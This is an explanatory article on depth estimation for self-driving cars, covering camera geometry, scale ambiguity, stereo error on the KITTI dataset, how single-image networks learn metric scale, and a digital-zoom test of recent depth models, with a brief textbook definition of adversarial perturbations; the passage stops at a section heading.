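# Scale-ambiguous and metric depth estimation, and adversarial attacks on the depth perception of autonomous vehicles

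## Why one camera leaves the size of a scene open and two cameras fix it

Depth estimation is the task of working out how far away the visible surfaces in a scene are, using images or other sensor readings. Robots, augmented-reality devices and self-driving cars depend on it. The usual output is a depth map, an image-sized grid that holds one distance for each pixel. A car can get those distances from a laser scanner (lidar), which times how long light pulses take to return. It can also get them from two cameras side by side (stereo vision), or from one camera and a neural network trained to estimate distance from a single picture (monocular depth estimation). Cameras appeal to carmakers largely because they are cheaper than laser scanners. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) put the price of a 64-beam scanner at around $75,000.

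A car that has to brake needs distances in metres. Knowing that the lorry ahead is twice as far away as the cyclist is little use if the cyclist might be at 10 m or at 50 m. Geometry, mostly at school level, determines whether cameras can supply distances in metres. Whether someone can deliberately make those distances wrong depends on the neural networks that process the images, which can give badly wrong answers after small, deliberately computed changes to an image. Such attacks are hard to understand without the geometry, because they can only exploit what the images leave open or what the software does with them.

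In all the formulas below, depth is the distance to an object along the viewing axis, the line that points straight out of the camera. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (Jiang, Holzel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes depth from range, the straight-line distance from the sensor to the object, which is what a laser scanner measures. A signpost at a range of 20 m, 30 degrees off the axis, has a depth of 20 × cos 30° = 17.3 m. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines depth along each pixel's own line of sight. For an obstacle straight ahead, the two definitions give the same distance.

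### One image

The standard model of a camera has no lens. In the pinhole camera, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, light from the scene passes through a single small aperture and falls on an image plane behind it. Put the origin at the aperture, with X pointing right, Y down and Z forward. A ray from the point (X, Y, Z) goes through the aperture and lands at a position (u, v) on the image plane, a distance f behind. The ray makes two triangles with the axis, one outside the camera with sides X and Z and one inside with sides u and f. They have the same angles, so u/f = X/Z, and likewise for the vertical direction:

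u = fX/Z,  v = fY/Z

(The real image is upside down; the formulas omit the sign.) The focal length f is measured in pixels, as is usual in computer vision, and u and v are measured from the principal point, where the axis meets the image. The focal length and principal point are among the camera's intrinsics, its internal parameters. Real lenses distort the image somewhat, and software corrects this before anyone applies the formula. With f = 721 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide at a depth of 20 m covers 721 × 1.8/20 ≈ 65 pixels.

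Now multiply every coordinate in the scene by the same number s. The point moves to (sX, sY, sZ), and its image lands at

f(sX)/(sZ) = fX/Z = u.

The s cancels for every point and any positive s, so the scaled scene and the original give the same picture, pixel for pixel. The 65 pixels could come from a car 3.6 m wide at 40 m, on a road twice as wide, photographed from twice the height, or from a model 18 cm wide at 2 m. This is the scale ambiguity, and higher resolution does not remove it.

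One image leaves more than the overall size open, because the algebra doesn't require all points to share the same s. A single point can move along its own ray and still land on the same pixel, so any depth map is compatible with a given photograph, including the flat one that would be correct if the camera had photographed a print of the scene. Knowledge of how scenes usually look rules out the absurd depth maps. *Any to Full* (2026) lists texture gradients, object sizes and occlusions as the cues from which relative depth can follow. Most such cues are the same at any scale. For example, a pedestrian who hides part of a parked car is nearer than the car, both in the real street and in a model of it. Familiar size is an exception, because someone who knows that cars are about 1.8 m wide can calculate that a car 65 pixels wide is 20 m away. Some single-image networks output metres by learning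 regularities like this. *Any to Full* still regards the ambiguity as fundamentally unsolved wherever reliable metric measurements are missing.

An unknown focal length also leaves depth ambiguous. If f and Z both double and X stays the same, u = fX/Z again does not change, so a car of ordinary width at 40 m through the longer lens covers the same 65 pixels as it does at 20 m through the original one. A program that uses the wrong focal length can therefore get every depth wrong by the same factor, even if it is given the car's exact width.

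### Video from one moving camera

Moving the camera helps recover the shape of a scene, because nearby things sweep across the picture faster than distant ones. It helps recover the size only if the distance the camera travelled is known from another source.

Suppose the camera turns by a rotation R and moves by a displacement T between two frames. A fixed point with coordinates P in the first frame then has coordinates P′ = RP + T in the second. Multiply the scene and the displacement by s:

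R(sP) + sT = s(RP + T) = sP′.

The point's coordinates are scaled by s in both frames, so by the previous argument both pictures stay the same, and the reasoning extends to any number of frames. *Some Aspects of Geometric Computer Vision for Analysing Dynamical Scenes* (2019), which deals with automotive cameras, writes the unknown as a factor γ in front of the displacement, then solves one system of linear equations for the depths of all points, up to the same factor γ. If only the camera moves, a single unknown factor remains for the whole scene, which is an improvement over a single image, where every pixel could have its own.

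A camera that takes ten pictures a second on a car driving at 50 km/h moves 1.39 m between frames. A car at 100 km/h in a world where everything is twice as large would record the same film. The speedometer reading settles the scale, and two successive frames then work much like images from a pair of cameras 1.39 m apart. They are poorly suited to the view ahead, because when the car drives straight forward, a point on the camera's axis has X = 0 in both frames, so it stays at u = 0 whatever its depth. Other traffic also moves between frames, and images from a single camera are not in general enough to distinguish a near, slow object from a far, fast one. *Self-Supervised Monocular Scene Flow Estimation* (2020) estimates the three-dimensional motion of everything in view, and obtains the missing scale by training on image pairs from two cameras with a known arrangement.

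### Two cameras a known distance apart

Place a second camera to the right of the first at a distance B, the baseline, with the two axes parallel and the focal lengths equal. A point that has horizontal coordinate X for the left camera has X − B for the right one, at the same depth Z. The two images are

u_L = fX/Z,  u_R = f(X − B)/Z.

Subtract. The unknown X drops out, and what remains is the disparity d, the horizontal shift of the point between the two pictures:

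d = u_L − u_R = fB/Z,  and so  Z = fB/d.

Both f and d are measured in pixels, so f/d has no units, and B is the only length from which the formula computes depth. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) notes that the depth comes out in whatever unit the user enters for the baseline. The earlier proof fails here because enlarging the scene by s without moving the cameras reduces the disparity from fB/Z to fB/(sZ), which changes the pictures. They would stay the same only if the distance between the cameras also grew by s.

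The value entered for the baseline B during training sets the size of the predicted scene but doesn't affect its shapes. Monodepth2, a well-known network that learns single-image depth, was trained with a baseline of 0.1 for the KITTI test car instead of the true 0.54 m. *CCNeXt* (2025) follows the same procedure and states that every predicted depth must be multiplied by 5.4 to convert it to metres. A permitted range of 0.1 to 100 units therefore becomes 0.54 to 540 m.

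### The KITTI car

Much of the evidence about depth estimation for driving comes from KITTI, a set of recordings made from a VW Passat estate car in and around Karlsruhe in the autumn of 2011. According to *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, the car carried two greyscale and two colour cameras 1.65 m above the road, with a baseline of about 54 cm for each pair, and a 64-beam laser scanner with an accuracy of 2 cm and a range of 120 m. Researchers score their programs against the laser's distances, known as ground truth. For the original stereo benchmark, described in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun selected 194 image pairs for training and 195 for testing. They merged the laser scans from five frames before and five frames after each picture, projected the points into the image, and removed ambiguous areas such as windows and fences by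 hand. This gave about half the pixels a reference value. A second edition of the benchmark followed in 2015.

The team recalibrated the sensors after every day of recording, and the focal length varies a little. *calibs.py*, a third-party copy of the calibration values on GitHub, lists 721.5, 707.0, 718.3, 707.1 and 718.9 pixels for the five days. You et al. take f = 721 pixels and B = 0.54 m as typical, which gives fB ≈ 389 pixel-metres. A point at 10 m then has a disparity of 38.9 pixels, and a point at 50 m has a disparity of 7.8 pixels. Using 721 for a day with a focal length of 707 would place everything 2% too far away, so a point at 50 m would appear to be at 51 m. This small error multiplies all distances by the same factor and leaves the shape of the scene unchanged.

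### What matching needs

To find the disparity that the formula needs, software matches each pixel in the left image to the pixel in the right image that shows the same bit of surface. It first rectifies the two images, warping them as if the cameras were perfectly parallel, so that matching pixels lie on the same row, as *Computer Stereo Vision for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. The most basic algorithm that You and colleagues describe tries every candidate shift along that row and keeps the one with the smallest pixel difference. Stereo networks such as PSMNet, which You and colleagues build on, compare learned features instead of raw colours and average all the candidate shifts, weighted by how well each one matches. PSMNet considers shifts from 0 to 191 pixels, so on the KITTI car it cannot measure depths below about 2 m.

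Averaging the matching shifts can give a depth where there is no surface. At the edge of a car 10 m away, with a wall behind it at 50 m, a pixel might match about equally well at shifts of 39 and 8 pixels. The average is 23.5 pixels, which corresponds to a depth of 16.6 m, between the car and the wall.

*Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2020) gives the conditions under which the images alone determine the correct match, two of which fail in every street scene. The surface must look equally bright from both positions, as matt paint does but a polished bonnet does not. It must also be locally smooth, under constant light, visible to both cameras, and textured distinctively enough that each patch differs from its neighbours.

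First, each camera sees some background that near objects hide from the other. These background pixels have no match in the other image, so their disparity is undefined. The strip of such pixels beside an object is as wide as the difference between the object's disparity and the background's. Beside the car at 10 m in front of the wall at 50 m, about 31 columns of wall appear in only one image. Second, a pixel on a blank surface has too many possible matches. On a plain white trailer or a clear sky, any shift within the blank area fits equally well, which the literature calls the aperture problem. Stereo networks still return a value for every pixel. In these regions they fill in from what they learned in training, which puts them in nearly the same position as a network with a single image. Stereo networks can also be fooled on well-textured surfaces, which is more surprising because a correct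 match can be found there.

The remaining assumption is that the cameras are calibrated correctly, and errors in the baseline and in the angle affect depth differently. A wrong baseline multiplies every depth by the same factor. *MorphEyes* (2020), which describes a quadrotor drone that can change the spacing of its two cameras in flight, reports a calibration error of at most 1.83 mm, about 0.7% of the baseline, so all the drone's distances could be off by 0.7%. If one camera turns sideways by a small angle, its picture shifts, and every disparity near the centre changes by about the same number of pixels. On the KITTI car, a turn of 0.08 degrees shifts the picture by one pixel, which is a small error for a nearby object with a disparity of 78 pixels but a large one for a distant object with a disparity of 8.

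*Flexible Stereo* (2017) shows how large the depth error can get when the mount bends. Its cameras sat on a fixed-wing aircraft, and software that treated their arrangement as rigid made an average depth error of over 16 m in scenes with a mean depth of 122 m. In some frames, matching failed almost completely. Re-estimating the arrangement during flight reduced the error to 2.2 m. Cars are stiffer than wings, but the KITTI team still recalibrated its rig every day, even though nobody had touched it.

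### How a pixel becomes metres of error

Suppose the disparity is wrong by a small amount δd. Differentiate Z = fB/d to get dZ/dd = −fB/d², then replace d by fB/Z:

δZ ≈ (Z²/fB) · δd  (ignoring the sign).

The error grows with the square of the distance. As a fraction of the distance, δZ/Z, it equals δd/d, so what counts is how large the mistake is compared with the disparity itself. For the KITTI car, with fB = 389, a mistake of one whole pixel has these effects, worked out from the exact formula Z = fB/d:

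| True depth | Correct disparity | Reading, one pixel too many | Reading, one pixel too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 77.9 px | 4.94 m | 5.07 m |
| 10 m | 38.9 px | 9.75 m | 10.26 m |
| 20 m | 19.5 px | 19.0 m | 21.1 m |
| 50 m | 7.8 px | 44.3 m | 57.4 m |
| 80 m | 4.9 px | 66.4 m | 100.7 m |

You et al. quote depth errors of 10 cm at 5 m (the table gives 6 or 7 cm) and 5.8 m at 50 m, the length of a car. The 5.8 m figure is for a disparity one pixel too large. A disparity one pixel too small gives a larger error, 7.4 m at the same distance, and the error is in the dangerous direction because the obstacle seems farther away than it is. The approximate law gives 6.4 m in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

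A matching error of one pixel is pessimistic for a good matcher on a good surface. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* reports about 0.1 pixel for systems that rely on ambient light and treats this error as the same at all distances, which makes the square law useful in practice. Jiang and colleagues assume 0.2 pixels. On the KITTI car, these matching errors produce depth errors of 0.6 m and 1.3 m at 50 m, and four times as much at 100 m. Doubling the baseline halves the depth error if the system is otherwise unchanged. Jiang and colleagues consider cameras 1 m apart with a focal length of 1,222 pixels, for which a matching error of 0.2 pixels would produce a depth error of 0.4 m at 50 m. They acknowledge that engineers long thought such wide rigs impractical because wind and vibration disturb the alignment, and they credit automatic recalibration, which their employer, a manufacturer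 of stereo systems, sells, with changing this.

Scores on the KITTI stereo benchmark can obscure all of this because they count errors in pixels. By default, a disparity is acceptable if it lies within three pixels of the truth. *Stereo Matching by Training a Convolutional Neural Network to Compare Image Patches* (2015) translates this tolerance into depth errors of 3 cm at 2 m and 80 cm at 10 m. By the same calculation, a reading of 81 m counts as correct for an object 50 m away. In the benchmark's 2015 edition, a pixel is wrong only if its disparity is also off by more than 5%, according to *On the Synergies between Machine Learning and Binocular Stereo for Depth Estimation* (2020). This loosens the test for near objects but doesn't change it for far ones.

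The errors also don't average out over an object. You et al. observed that stereo methods detect cars reliably but place the whole car too near or too far. In their example, the points trace the car's shape but lie about 2 m outside its true position. A depth estimate can therefore be metric, meaning that it is given in metres, and still be wrong by metres.

### Three kinds of depth

Take three surfaces at true depths of 10, 20 and 40 m.

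Metric depth is depth in metres, which a driving program can compare directly with a stopping distance. For objects 10, 20 and 40 metres away, a perfect metric system returns 10, 20 and 40. A system that returns 11, 19 and 43 is inaccurate but still metric.

Up-to-scale depth is correct except for one unknown positive factor that multiplies every value. For example, a system might return depths of 2.5, 5 and 10 for three surfaces. The ratios between these depths are correct, as are all angles and proportions in the scene. One known distance is enough to find the factor. If the first surface is 10 m away, the factor is 4, so the other two are 20 m and 40 m away. Ideally, a single moving camera gives up-to-scale depth.

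Affine-invariant depth is correct except for an unknown factor and an unknown added constant. Outputs of 2, 3 and 5 qualify, because 10 × output − 10 gives 10, 20 and 40. The order is right but the proportions are not, since the second surface now seems only one and a half times as far as the first. Many networks apply the same freedom to inverse depth, 1/Z, which like disparity is large for near things and small for far ones. *CeRLP* (2026), a navigation system for robots, writes the relation as

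1/Z = s₁ · p + s₂,

where p is the network's output. With s₁ = 0.075 and s₂ = 0.025, the three surfaces have outputs of 1, 0.333 and 0. Anyone who took these for plain inverse depths and turned them over would get 1, 3 and infinity. Two known distances are enough to find both constants, in principle. With real, noisy outputs more are welcome, and *Learning Image-Adaptive Scale Fields for Metric Depth Recovery* (2026) goes further and lets the factor and the constant vary across the image, which is a looser relation than any of the three defined above.

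The added constant distorts the shape of the scene. Flat surfaces stay flat, but they tilt, and right angles stop being right angles. For example, a level road at height h below the camera has an inverse depth of v/(fh), which increases evenly down the image. If we add a constant c to this and convert back to coordinates, the road satisfies Y = h(1 − cZ), which is a slope. The slightly turned stereo camera produces the same distortion, because a fixed number of extra pixels of disparity adds a constant to inverse depth. Its output is labelled in metres but contains an affine error.

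Papers use the term "relative depth" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues use it for outputs with and without the added constant and state that it preserves proportions, which is true only without the constant. *DA²* (2025) reserves the term for affine-invariant depth and describes it as preserving only the order of depths, though it also preserves the ratio of two depth differences if the constant applies to depth. Even so, metric and up-to-scale depth keep the three-dimensional shape of a scene, while affine-invariant depth is not enough to rebuild it without the constant.

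### Terms for deliberate attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a network's input, computed by an attacker to cause a wrong output. The perturbation bound, written ε or ξ, is the most any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The largest bound that Wong and colleagues use is 0.02, about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which a person will hardly notice. An attacker with white-box access has the network itself, including its weights, and can calculate how the error responds to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method does this calculation once, then brightens or darkens each pixel by the full ε, whichever increases the error. Iterative versions take many smaller steps and recalculate after each. Against a stereo system, the attacker can alter one or both images. An attacker without access to the target can compute a perturbation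 on another network, and if it also works on the target, the perturbation transfers. Transfer can be one-sided. Wong and colleagues found pairs of stereo networks where a perturbation computed on the first badly disrupted the second but not the reverse.

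## Where single-image models get their metres

Many networks estimate depth in metres from a single picture, although the same picture could show a scene of any size. They learn the scale from training data that contain real lengths, or get part of it from the camera's focal length, which the user supplies. The distances for a new picture are therefore right only if the camera, vehicle and street are similar enough to those in the training data.

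### Lengths that enter during training

The most direct method is to train the network on images labelled with measured distances. Liu and colleagues list laser scanners, depth cameras, and reconstructions from many overlapping photographs as the usual sources of these labels. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between its output and the label at each labelled pixel. The outputs are in metres because the labels are in metres. On KITTI, the laser covers only about 5% of the pixels in an image, and the network has to fill in the rest.

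The network also learns the typical distances of its training scenes. Liu and colleagues note that early models trained indoors failed on KITTI's streets, and those trained on KITTI failed indoors, because the scenes differed in size and the cameras were different. In *UniDAC*, Ganesan, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the greatest depth at about 10 m for a typical indoor scene and 80 m for an outdoor one. Their model predicts an unscaled depth map from the early layers of the network, which respond to local detail, and the scale from the late layers, which summarise the whole image. In principle one scale factor would be enough for the whole map, but they found the unscaled depth slightly stretched in some regions and compressed in others, so they let the factor vary across the image.

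Training on stereo pairs needs no distance labels. In Monodepth2, described in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018), the network receives only one picture of the pair and predicts a depth for every pixel. From that depth, the focal length and the baseline, the training program calculates where each pixel should appear in the other picture. It copies the colours from those positions to build a second version of the first picture. Training reduces the difference between this version and the real one.

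For a surface 20 m from the KITTI car, the correct shift is 19.5 pixels. If the network predicts 40 m, the program uses a shift of 9.7 pixels, which usually lands on some other part of the street and produces a mismatch. The baseline therefore fixes the scale, as in ordinary stereo matching, but only during training. In use, Monodepth2 receives a single picture. Godard and colleagues also used the average of KITTI's focal lengths for all the training pictures. The daily values listed earlier lie within about 1% of their mean, so the depths the network learned were up to 1% too near or too far.

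Another version of Monodepth2 learns from the video of a single camera. A second network estimates how the camera moved between frames, and the program rebuilds each frame from its neighbours. Because the true distance the camera moved is unknown, nothing in the training fixes the scale. Before calculating the error, Godard and colleagues therefore multiply each depth map from this version by the factor that makes its median equal to the median of the laser's distances. The video version has an absolute relative error of 0.115 on KITTI, which means its distances are off by an average of 11.5% of the true distance. The stereo version reaches 0.109 without this correction. Despite the similar scores, a car without a laser scanner could use only the stereo version, because the video version needs the laser's distances to set its scale.

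The stereo version's scale is specific to the KITTI cameras, and there is some evidence that it doesn't transfer well to other images. Godard and colleagues also tested their networks on Make3D, an older set of outdoor photographs with laser scans. The version trained on both stereo and video, whose output they did not rescale, had an error of 0.374. The version trained on video alone, which again got the median correction, had an error of 0.322, although it had been the less accurate of the two on KITTI. A wrong scale would explain the reversal, but Godard and colleagues warn that Make3D's photographs and scans do not line up well, so the comparison is only suggestive.

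The car's speed can supply the missing length during training if the program penalises the motion network for any displacement that disagrees with the speedometer. Once the motion is in metres, the depths must be too, or the rebuilt frame will not match the real one. PackNet, which also learns from video, can use the car's speed this way. *FSNet* (2023) does something similar with a robot's recorded positions and orientations, and needs neither a second camera nor a laser scanner. The network learns any error in the recorded motion, so if the speedometer reads 2% high throughout training, the network's depths will be 2% too large.

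### Familiar sizes and the point where an object meets the road

To apply its metres to a new picture, a network needs something in the picture to attach them to. One candidate is the usual size of things, as in the earlier example of a car 1.8 m wide. For an object of true height L that covers ℓ pixels, the calculation is

Z = fL/ℓ,

where f is the focal length of the training camera. The result is only as good as the guess about the height. A network that took a child 1.2 m tall for an adult of 1.7 m would place a child standing 20 m away at 28 m.

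The other candidate is the point where an object meets the road, and it works for objects of any size. Suppose that the road is flat and the camera looks along it from a height H. Every point on the road then lies at Y = H below the camera, and the pinhole formula puts it y = fH/Z pixels below the horizon. Solve for Z:

Z = fH/y.

On the KITTI car, with f = 721 pixels and H = 1.65 m, the product fH is 1,190 pixel-metres. The wheels of a car 10 m away touch the road 119 pixels below the horizon, and at 50 m they touch it 24 pixels below. The formula has the same form as the stereo formula Z = fB/d, with the camera's height in place of the baseline. The height is about three times the baseline, so a one-pixel error at 50 m changes the distance by about 2 m, compared with about 6 m for stereo.

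The distance estimate is wrong if the program misplaces the horizon. If the front of the car dips by one degree under braking, the whole view moves up by about 12.6 pixels. A program that still uses the old horizon row then measures the wheels of a car 50 m ahead as only 11 pixels below it, and calculates a distance of 106 m. The error makes the obstacle seem farther away while the driver is braking for it. Slopes cause similar errors.

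Changing the camera's height has a simpler effect, because it scales every estimated distance by the same factor and preserves the shape of the scene. Suppose that a network has learned the rule for H = 1.65 m, but the camera is on a van, 2 m above the road. An object 20 m away now meets the road 72 pixels below the horizon, which the network converts to 16.5 m. With the camera at 1.3 m on a low sports car, the network would place the same object 25.4 m away. The scale factor is 1.65 divided by the true camera height in metres.

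### What the early driving networks relied on

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested whether networks judge an object's distance by its size or by its vertical position in the image. They used four networks trained for driving scenes. MonoDepth, the predecessor of Monodepth2, learned from stereo pairs, two others learned from video, and the fourth learned from stereo pairs and some laser distances. They cut cars and other objects out of KITTI pictures and pasted them into others at plausible positions, then simulated moving them away in small steps, up to three times the original distance. In one set of pictures the car shrank and its wheels moved up towards the horizon, as they would in reality. In a second set the wheels moved up but the car kept its size, and in a third the car shrank but its wheels stayed in place.

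When both the car's position and its size in the image changed, three of the four networks followed the true distance, and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four still estimated the distance roughly correctly, though MonoDepth's estimates scattered more. When only the size changed, none of the networks' distance estimates changed, even when the car shrank to a third of its width.

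A network that depends on position needs to know where the horizon is. Van Dijk and de Croon found that the networks detect camera tilt but underestimate it. Across ordinary KITTI pictures, where the horizon moves by about 10 pixels either way, the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth map moved by only 0.60 pixels for each pixel of true movement. In a second test, they cropped the pictures at different heights to imitate a tilt of two to three degrees. For this test, the paper's earlier version, van Dijk and de Croon (2019), gives 0.71 for MonoDepth. If the network corrected obstacle distances for the same share of the tilt, the one-degree dip described above would change its estimate for a car at 50 m to about 59 to 63 m, instead of 106 m.

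The networks also have to find where an object touches the ground. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth returned a flat, empty road. Adding a dark shadow underneath made both appear, the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. Plain black triangles appeared as obstacles at the distance of their lowest point. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, so the network had learned to look for a strong edge there.

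Later work supports part of this. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, tested Monodepth2 on upside-down street images. It still placed near surfaces in the lower half, which now showed sky, and far ones in the upper half, which showed the road. Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the pasting experiments with DPT, a newer, transformer-based network. DPT depended less on the point of contact than MonoDepth and detected the fridge without a shadow, but it didn't use size as a cue either. DPT had also trained on far more images before its final training on KITTI, so the improvement may come from the data rather than the design.

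A network that a carmaker trains on one car learns that car's camera height, tilt and focal length along with the streets. Van Dijk and de Croon point out that a network that assumes a fixed camera position can't simply be moved to a different set-up. Some methods instead use the road explicitly. *FSNet* cites DNet, which sets the scale of its depth map from an estimated ground plane but fails on nuScenes, a driving dataset in which many pictures show no clear stretch of ground.

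### The focal length, supplied or estimated

A model meant for any camera cannot learn a single focal length. Recent models deal with this in different ways.

Metric3D requires the camera's intrinsics. It estimates depth as if every picture had been taken by the same "canonical" camera, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and then multiplies the result by f/1000, where f is the real camera's focal length in pixels. The multiplication corrects for differences in focal length, so the network doesn't have to. For example, a car 1.8 m wide that covers 65 pixels in a KITTI picture would be 27.7 m from the canonical camera. KITTI's focal length is about 721 pixels, so multiplying by 0.721 gives the correct distance of 20 m.

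Depth Pro, UniDepthV2 and MoGe-2 estimate the camera parameters from the image. Depth Pro predicts the field of view, the angle the image covers, and combines it with the image width in pixels to get the focal length. It then multiplies a camera-independent depth map by this focal length. UniDepthV2 predicts the direction of the light ray for each pixel and uses these directions to compute depth. MoGe-2 predicts a three-dimensional point for each pixel and the camera intrinsics. The widely used Depth Anything V2 has separate indoor and outdoor models for metric depth, and both predict metres directly from pixels without estimating the camera parameters.

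### A zoomed picture is a picture of a squashed street

To estimate the focal length, a model has to tell a long lens from a short distance, and the pinhole formula shows why this is hard. Multiply the focal length by s and leave everything else alone. A point at (X, Y, Z) then appears at

u = (sf)X/Z = fX/(Z/s),

and the same holds for the vertical direction. The right-hand side is the image of a point at (X, Y, Z/s) in the original camera. A picture with an s-fold zoom is therefore identical, pixel for pixel, to an unzoomed picture of a scene that someone has squashed along the viewing axis by the factor s.

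With s = 2, a car at 40 m moves to 20 m. Its width and height stay the same, but if it is 4.5 m long and points along the road, its length shrinks to 2.25 m. Angles also change. Two walls that meet at a right angle, each at 45 degrees to the viewing axis, now meet at 127 degrees.

Multiplying the whole scene by one number, as in the scale ambiguity, changes its sizes but not its shapes. A street at half size keeps all its right angles and proportions, but its cars are 90 cm wide, so a model could detect the error from knowledge of ordinary sizes but not from knowledge of ordinary shapes. In the squashed street, by contrast, every car has an ordinary width and height, and a model has to rely on the cars being too short from front to back and the corners too blunt. A flat wall facing the camera provides no such evidence, because it has no extent along the axis and squashing only moves it nearer.

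A depth map contains only Z, so it cannot show which of the two errors a car has made. Software computes a point's sideways position as X = uZ/f. Suppose a model halves every depth after a twofold zoom. If the software uses the new focal length, 2f, it halves every X too and gets a small street with the correct shape. If it still uses the old one, X stays the same and it gets the squashed street.

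### The digital-zoom test

Noor and Arifin (2026) use this geometry to test models in *Zoom In, Scale Out*. They crop a picture and enlarge the crop to the original size, as a phone does when it zooms digitally. This multiplies the focal length by s, the ratio of the original width to the crop's width, but leaves the scene unchanged. A correct model must therefore return the same depth for every point still in view, and if it estimates the focal length, that estimate must grow by a factor of s. Neither check requires knowing the true distances.

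Real models miss both targets to some degree, which Noor and Arifin express with two exponents:

depth after zoom / depth before zoom ≈ s^(−α),
focal estimate after zoom / focal estimate before zoom ≈ s^β.

The correct values are α = 0 and β = 1. A model with α = 1 responds to a twofold zoom as if the camera had moved to half the distance. They used zooms of 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 on 800 pictures: 200 street scenes from KITTI, 200 indoor scenes from NYUv2, and 200 indoor and 200 outdoor scenes from DIODE. They fitted the exponents to each picture's results at all zooms, then took the median over the pictures. The last two columns of the table give the absolute relative error for the same part of the scene, from the original picture and at threefold zoom.

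| Model | Source of the focal length | α | β | Error, original | Error, 3× zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 Small | none | 0.95 | – | 0.336 | 0.652 |
| Depth Anything V2 Base | none | 0.85 | – | 0.335 | 0.599 |
| ZoeDepth | none | 0.61 | – | 0.302 | 0.539 |
| Depth Pro | estimated | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.293 | 0.459 |
| UniDepthV2 Small | estimated | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| MoGe-2 Small | estimated | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.277 | 0.465 |
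| Metric3D v2 Small | supplied, correct | −0.07 | – | 0.148 | 0.358 |
| Metric3D v2 Small | supplied, outdated | 0.93 | – | 0.148 | 0.628 |

After a threefold zoom, Depth Anything V2 Small predicts 35% of the earlier distance, almost as if the camera had moved to a third of the distance. In one KITTI image, its median depth fell from 28.5 m to 7.8 m, while the lidar measured 21.3 m. The models that estimate the focal length make about a third of this error, measured by the exponent α, but they do somewhat worse on KITTI alone, where α is between 0.35 and 0.60. UniDepthV2's large error without any zoom comes entirely from the outdoor DIODE images, where it greatly overestimates the scale.

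Metric3D passes the test when given the correct focal length, but its error still more than doubles at threefold zoom, so a stable scale doesn't guarantee accurate depth. When given the original picture's focal length, it does about as badly as Depth Anything V2. This row is the most relevant to a car, whose lens normally doesn't zoom. Software that crops or resizes pictures before they reach the model must update the focal length. If it halves the resolution but passes on the old value, Metric3D's final multiplication doubles every distance. Putting an extra lens in front of the camera also makes the supplied value wrong.

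Control experiments support the claim that changing the camera causes the error. Blurring a picture as much as a twofold zoom does, without zooming, changed the estimated depth by 1.3% for Depth Anything V2 Small and by at most 4.1% for any model in the table. Cropping the surroundings while leaving the centre at its original size changed Depth Anything V2 Small's estimate by only 4%, whereas enlarging the same content reduced it to 58% of its original value. Noor and Arifin also used 50 scenes that other researchers had photographed from a tripod with a real zoom lens. Depth Anything V2 Small had α = 0.76 with both the lens and the digital zoom. Depth Pro's estimates stayed the same on these scenes, so its errors depend on what is in the picture.

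Noor and Arifin then gave the models that estimate the focal length the true one. For Depth Pro, α fell from 0.31 to −0.03, and for MoGe-2 from 0.36 to −0.08. Depth Pro's zoom error therefore comes from its focal estimate, which a threefold zoom should triple but only about doubles. They explain this with a simple statistical model. Suppose the logarithms of the focal lengths in the training data have mean μ and variance τ², and the picture gives a reading x of the logarithm with an error of variance σ². The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

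μ + ρ(x − μ), with ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Zooming in by a factor of s raises x by log s but raises the estimate by only ρ log s, so β equals ρ. The weaker the evidence in the picture, the closer the estimate stays to the values for the cameras in the training data.

Supplying the true focal length didn't always help on ordinary pictures, however. On KITTI it cut Depth Pro's typical scale error from about 12% to 7%, but across all four datasets the error rose from about 15% to 21%. The network's depth had evidently adapted to its own focal estimates, so replacing them with the camera's specified focal length won't necessarily make the distances more accurate.

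Noor and Arifin conclude that Depth Anything V2 estimates distance mainly from apparent size, which seems to contradict van Dijk and de Croon. The zoom test cannot fully separate size from vertical position. A twofold zoom about the centre doubles both the width of a car and the gap in the picture between its wheels and a horizon near the centre, so a model that relies on Z = fL/ℓ and one that relies on Z = fH/y will both halve the estimated distance. Van Dijk and de Croon changed size and position separately, so their result is clearer for the networks they tested. The newer models probably do not tie distance to fixed rows of the picture, because zooms into the corners, which move the horizon up or down, gave exponents of the same order. They also don't seem to treat things of familiar size very differently. For Depth Anything V2 Small, α was 1.07 on people, cars and furniture and 1.01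 on walls, floors and roads.

The figures come from a preprint by Noor and Arifin, who state that AI agents, with limited direction, wrote and ran the experiment code, analysed the results and drafted the text, which the two then checked. Anyone can verify the geometry by hand, but the measured exponents depend on the code, which they have published.

They also tried to repair the models. Depth Pro's focal estimates deviate from the average by only a known fraction, β, of what they should, so they divided each deviation by β. This lowered α from 0.31 to 0.04 and left the scale error on ordinary pictures almost unchanged. Depth Anything V2 has no focal estimate to correct, so they trained the Small version further, on unlabelled pictures, to give the same depth before and after a zoom. It learned to treat blur as a sign of zooming instead, and blurring a KITTI picture without zooming then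 changed the predicted depths by 30%. Extra training on blurred, unzoomed pictures largely fixed this and brought α on KITTI from 1.03 to 0.05, but the error on ordinary KITTI pictures rose from 0.138 to 0.175.

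## Telling an error of scale from an error of structure

Multiplying every predicted distance by the same number can correct an error of scale but not an error of structure, such as a car placed at the wrong distance relative to the road around it. An evaluator can separate the two errors by finding the factor that brings the predicted distances closest to the true ones. The error of scale is how far this factor is from 1, and the error of structure is what remains after multiplying by it.

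### The factor and the scores

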